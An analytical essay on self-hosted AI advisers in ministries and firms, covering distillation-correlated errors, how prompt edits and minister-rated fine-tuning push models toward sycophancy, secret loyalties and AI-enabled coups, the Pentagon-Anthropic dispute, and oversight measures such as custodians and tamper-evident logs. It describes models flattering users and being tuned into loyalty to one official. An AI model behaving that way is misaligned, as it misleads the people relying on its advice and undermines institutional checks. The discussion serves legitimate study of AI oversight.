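This matters especially for the pairing a ministry is most likely to use, a leading American closed model and a leading Chinese open one. If Moonshot distilled American models, as a White House official has alleged, its Kimi model may have learned some of its factual errors and slants from the adviser it is supposed to check. For example, if a closed model has learned to play down the case for regulating its developer, an open model trained on its answers may do the same, and the two would then agree because they shared a slant.

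A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, may do well on the subjects those answers cover and worse on the rest. It could share the original model's mistakes on common questions and add more of its own on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's poor results at exploiting software flaws.

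A ministry can estimate the correlation between its two advisers' errors by asking both the same questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. Suppose each adviser gets 20 of 200 questions wrong, and 13 of those questions are the same. Both are then wrong on 6.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so the correlation is (0.065 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.6. The estimate is rough because there are so few shared mistakes, but it would distinguish closely related advisers from nearly independent ones.

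A weaker model may be the better second adviser if its errors overlap less with the closed model's. Suppose a second open model is wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the closed adviser's. Both would be wrong on about 3.6% of questions, compared with 6.4% for the more accurate pair. A fully open model such as Apertus could therefore be worth consulting even if it is well behind the frontier, because staff can check how much of its published training data was written by other models.

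## Who controls the adviser inside the government or firm

When a ministry hosts its own model, the power to edit prompts and retrain the model passes from the developer to somebody in the ministry, who may take orders from the minister. Even a ministry that chooses its models carefully could therefore end up with an adviser that never contradicts the minister.

### How independence from the developer can backfire

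The argument has four premises:

1. An adviser protects against a leader's bad judgment only if it can disagree with the leader.
2. Anyone who can edit a model's prompts, training examples and weights can stop it from disagreeing.
3. Self-hosting gives that power to the institution that runs the model.
4. The institution's leader can direct the staff who hold the power.

If all four are true, an institution that frees its adviser from the developer may make the adviser more dependent on the person it advises. Staff wouldn't need to retrain the model, because they could add a line to the system prompt telling it to treat the minister's rent freeze as settled and focus on presenting the policy well.

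Self-hosting mostly increases a power that already exists. A customer of a closed service can write such an instruction too, but the developer's training and rules limit what the instruction can achieve, and the customer can't alter the weights. Leaders also differ in how much control they have over the staff who run the server. A Dutch minister would find it hard to order changes from SSC-ICT, which serves several ministries. A president whose own office ran the server could do so easily, as could a founder who controlled a company's board.

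Leaders can already ignore advice they dislike, but silencing an adviser can do more harm because it also misleads other people. Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a competitor and shows the board an AI analysis that finds the price reasonable. The directors would give the analysis much less weight if they knew that staff had told the model to assume the deal would go ahead.

### How a minister's ratings reward agreement

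A leader can also remove the disagreement unintentionally. Suppose a ministry asks its minister to rate the adviser's answers, then fine-tunes the model on the highly rated ones. 100 of the minister's questions rest on a mistaken premise, which the model accepts in 40 answers and corrects in 60. The minister gives high ratings to 70% of the answers that accept the premise but only 30% of those that correct it, because people tend to see a correction of their own beliefs as an error.

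The training set then contains 28 agreeing answers and 18 correcting ones. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, it will accept mistaken premises 61% of the time instead of 40%. Each further round of rating and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 70/30.

| Rounds of training | Model that accepted 40% of mistaken premises | Model that accepted 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% |
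| One | 61% | 11% |
| Two | 78% | 22% |
| Three | 89% | 40% |

The percentages are invented, but research supports the assumption that people prefer agreement. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher than those of a less sycophantic one, and had more confidence in its competence and integrity. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an AI designed to be objective an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Users of the objective AI also seemed more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than users of the ordinary version, although that result is less certain. A good adviser should sometimes make a minister less confident in an opinion, but the minister might then give it a low rating.

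Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such preferences affect a model. In a standard form of training, software first learns from people's comparisons to predict a reward, r, for each answer. Under ideal conditions, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

original probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. They prove that if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, even gentle training makes the model agree more. The table follows the same formula, with each round adding one to β and a difference in reward of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

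They then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a previous one. For 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from more attempts increased agreement on those questions but reduced it on the others. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always make a model flatter its user, and a minister who rewarded useful objections could train the model to make more of them.

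The ministry's arrangement is risky, though, because the minister both asks the questions and rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest in this case, since a rater who shares the questioner's mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, the ministry should have other people rate the answers, preferably without telling them what the minister thinks. That would be only a partial remedy, because the ratings that helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic came from huge numbers of users.

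Replacing the minister might not solve the problem either. A model trained on one minister's ratings could learn to agree with whoever is asking or with that minister's opinions, because the ratings don't distinguish between the two. The successor could therefore inherit a model that flatters every user or one that favors the previous minister's policies.

### Loyalty to officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, warns that heads of government could deploy AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders who want to seize power illegally now need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems that obeyed only the leader did their work, the leader would no longer need that cooperation. The paper recommends that AI systems in government follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.

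Their argument rests on future scenarios and mainly concerns systems that act rather than advise. But an adviser can provide a smaller version of the same check. An official asked to draft an unlawful order may object or warn a colleague, whereas a model tuned to please the leader would probably just draft it. Unlike a secret loyalty planted by a developer, this loyalty doesn't have to be hidden from the owner. The owner asked for it, so a model that showed it would pass the owner's own tests.

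In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US government has a conflict of interest. Every institution that can currently evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to look for ones that favour the executive.

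The executive also has the means to influence developers. It buys their products, grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces competition law, and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The foundation argues that companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants, so officials would not have to ask for a biased model. As a precedent for more direct pressure, it cites the Biden administration's efforts to make social media companies remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

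The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or as a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions, report to Congress and publish what it could. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial models immediately.

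The foundation shows that the incentive exists, but it gives no example of an administration planting a loyalty in a model. Its argument is stronger for self-hosted models. An administration that wants a closed model to favour it has to persuade or pressure a company, whose employees might object or talk to the press, while one that hosts its own model needs only the cooperation of a few of its own staff.

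### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer's terms can sometimes restrain a government, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed. The two sides disagreed about how the Pentagon could use a model, not about the quality of the model's advice. Still, the case illustrates a restraint that a government may escape by hosting its own model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, arguing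 that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

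Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits by technical means. It couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In these respects the arrangement was closer to self-hosting than to an ordinary service. The limits existed only in a contract, and they mattered because the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

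Courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door into Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thus treated updates as a way for a developer to exert influence even if it can't touch the copy in use. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that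 the court probably will.

The Pentagon meanwhile found other suppliers, including OpenAI, which had agreed by 28 February to provide models for the department's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. A new supplier therefore didn't necessarily free the Pentagon from all limits.

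On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use". In an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), its technology chief, Emil Michael, called relying on one partner "irresponsible" and said the new suppliers offered both open-source and proprietary models. TechSpot notes that the Pentagon can inspect and modify open models such as Nvidia's. If it runs one under a permissive licence, it doesn't need the developer's permission for a new use, and it can train the model to stop refusing requests.

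### Whether a developer should have that power

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in more measured terms that the military can't plan with confidence if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond its usage limits, but a commander would understandably not want to have to ask for an exception.

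A developer's limits can also serve its own interests. Anthropic, for example, planned to degrade Fable 5 for people training competing models, but abandoned the plan. Other limits are merely clumsy. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Voters can't remove a company's directors, and voters in other countries have even less say over an American company than Americans do.

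Courts, legislators and voters can be weak checks on a government's use of AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that Congress has not legislated on AI in national security. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are its own policy, so it could change them and still describe the result as lawful use. Elections come years apart, and voters can't see a ministry's system prompt.

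The case against the developer is convincing about who should make the decision, but it gives much less support to a minister's control over the advice. A minister who hears a strong objection to a rent freeze can still impose one and answer to parliament for it, so hearing the objection does not undermine anyone's democratic authority. It would therefore make sense to protect the adviser's independence through public institutions or a firm's board instead of relying on a foreign company's contract.

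### Protecting disagreement

The most useful step is probably to give the model to a custodian who doesn't report to the person it advises. A government could choose its audit office or a shared IT service, and a firm could choose a committee of independent directors. A minister could ask for shorter answers or a better document collection, but only the custodian could change the prompts or the weights, and only with a second person's approval. The custodian could then refuse a request to stop the model from raising legal risks.

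Giving a custodian control of the model works only if the leader can't easily dismiss the custodian or cut the budget. The custodian also gains much of the power that the developer lost, so someone has to check the custodian. A custodian also can't stop a minister from consulting a more agreeable chatbot on a phone.

A log of every change makes interference easier to discover. IAPS recommends tamper-proof logging and auditable records of training data for AI developers, and a ministry could keep both. Each log entry would record the date, the old and new prompt text or hashes of the old and new weights, the reason for the change, and who approved it. It would also include a hash of the previous entry, so if someone later altered an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one in the next entry. To hide the alteration, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and an outside body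 that held a recent hash would notice.

The log can't show what a change does to the advice. An entry that reads "improved tone" might describe harmless editing or the removal of most objections. The log also doesn't record interference outside the system, such as an official leaving a critical report out of the document collection, unless changes to the collection are logged too.

The custodian can measure the effect of a change by keeping an untouched original and giving both versions the same proposals. Suppose 100 of these contain a serious flaw, and the original detects it in 62 cases but the ministry's version in only 35. The gap of 27 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The custodian should also include 100 sound proposals, because otherwise a model that flagged every proposal as flawed would get a perfect score. The original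 has the developer's slants and may flatter people too, so it isn't a neutral standard. If both versions scored low, the ministry would not have caused the problem, but the minister would still have a poor adviser.

Outside testers can look for problems that the custodian missed or chose not to report. Self-hosting makes this easier because the owner can give them the weights. They should take their copy from the running system without warning and check its hash. Otherwise, the ministry could give them a more candid version than the minister uses. Secrecy is the main obstacle. Testers of a defence ministry's adviser would need security clearances, and an executive that controlled the clearances could keep critical testers out.

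Legislators could also use the model themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, so anyone who tests those products is also testing what the offices use. Outsiders cannot test a ministry's private version in this way. Parliament could require the ministry to provide both its current version, including the system prompt, and the original. Legislators given only the ministry's version might absorb the minister's bias when they are meant to scrutinise it. Members might not be allowed to see the confidential documents behind a recommendation, but they could test both versions on published proposals. If the original listed six objections to the rent freeze and the ministry's version listed one, a committee could ask the minister to explain the difference.
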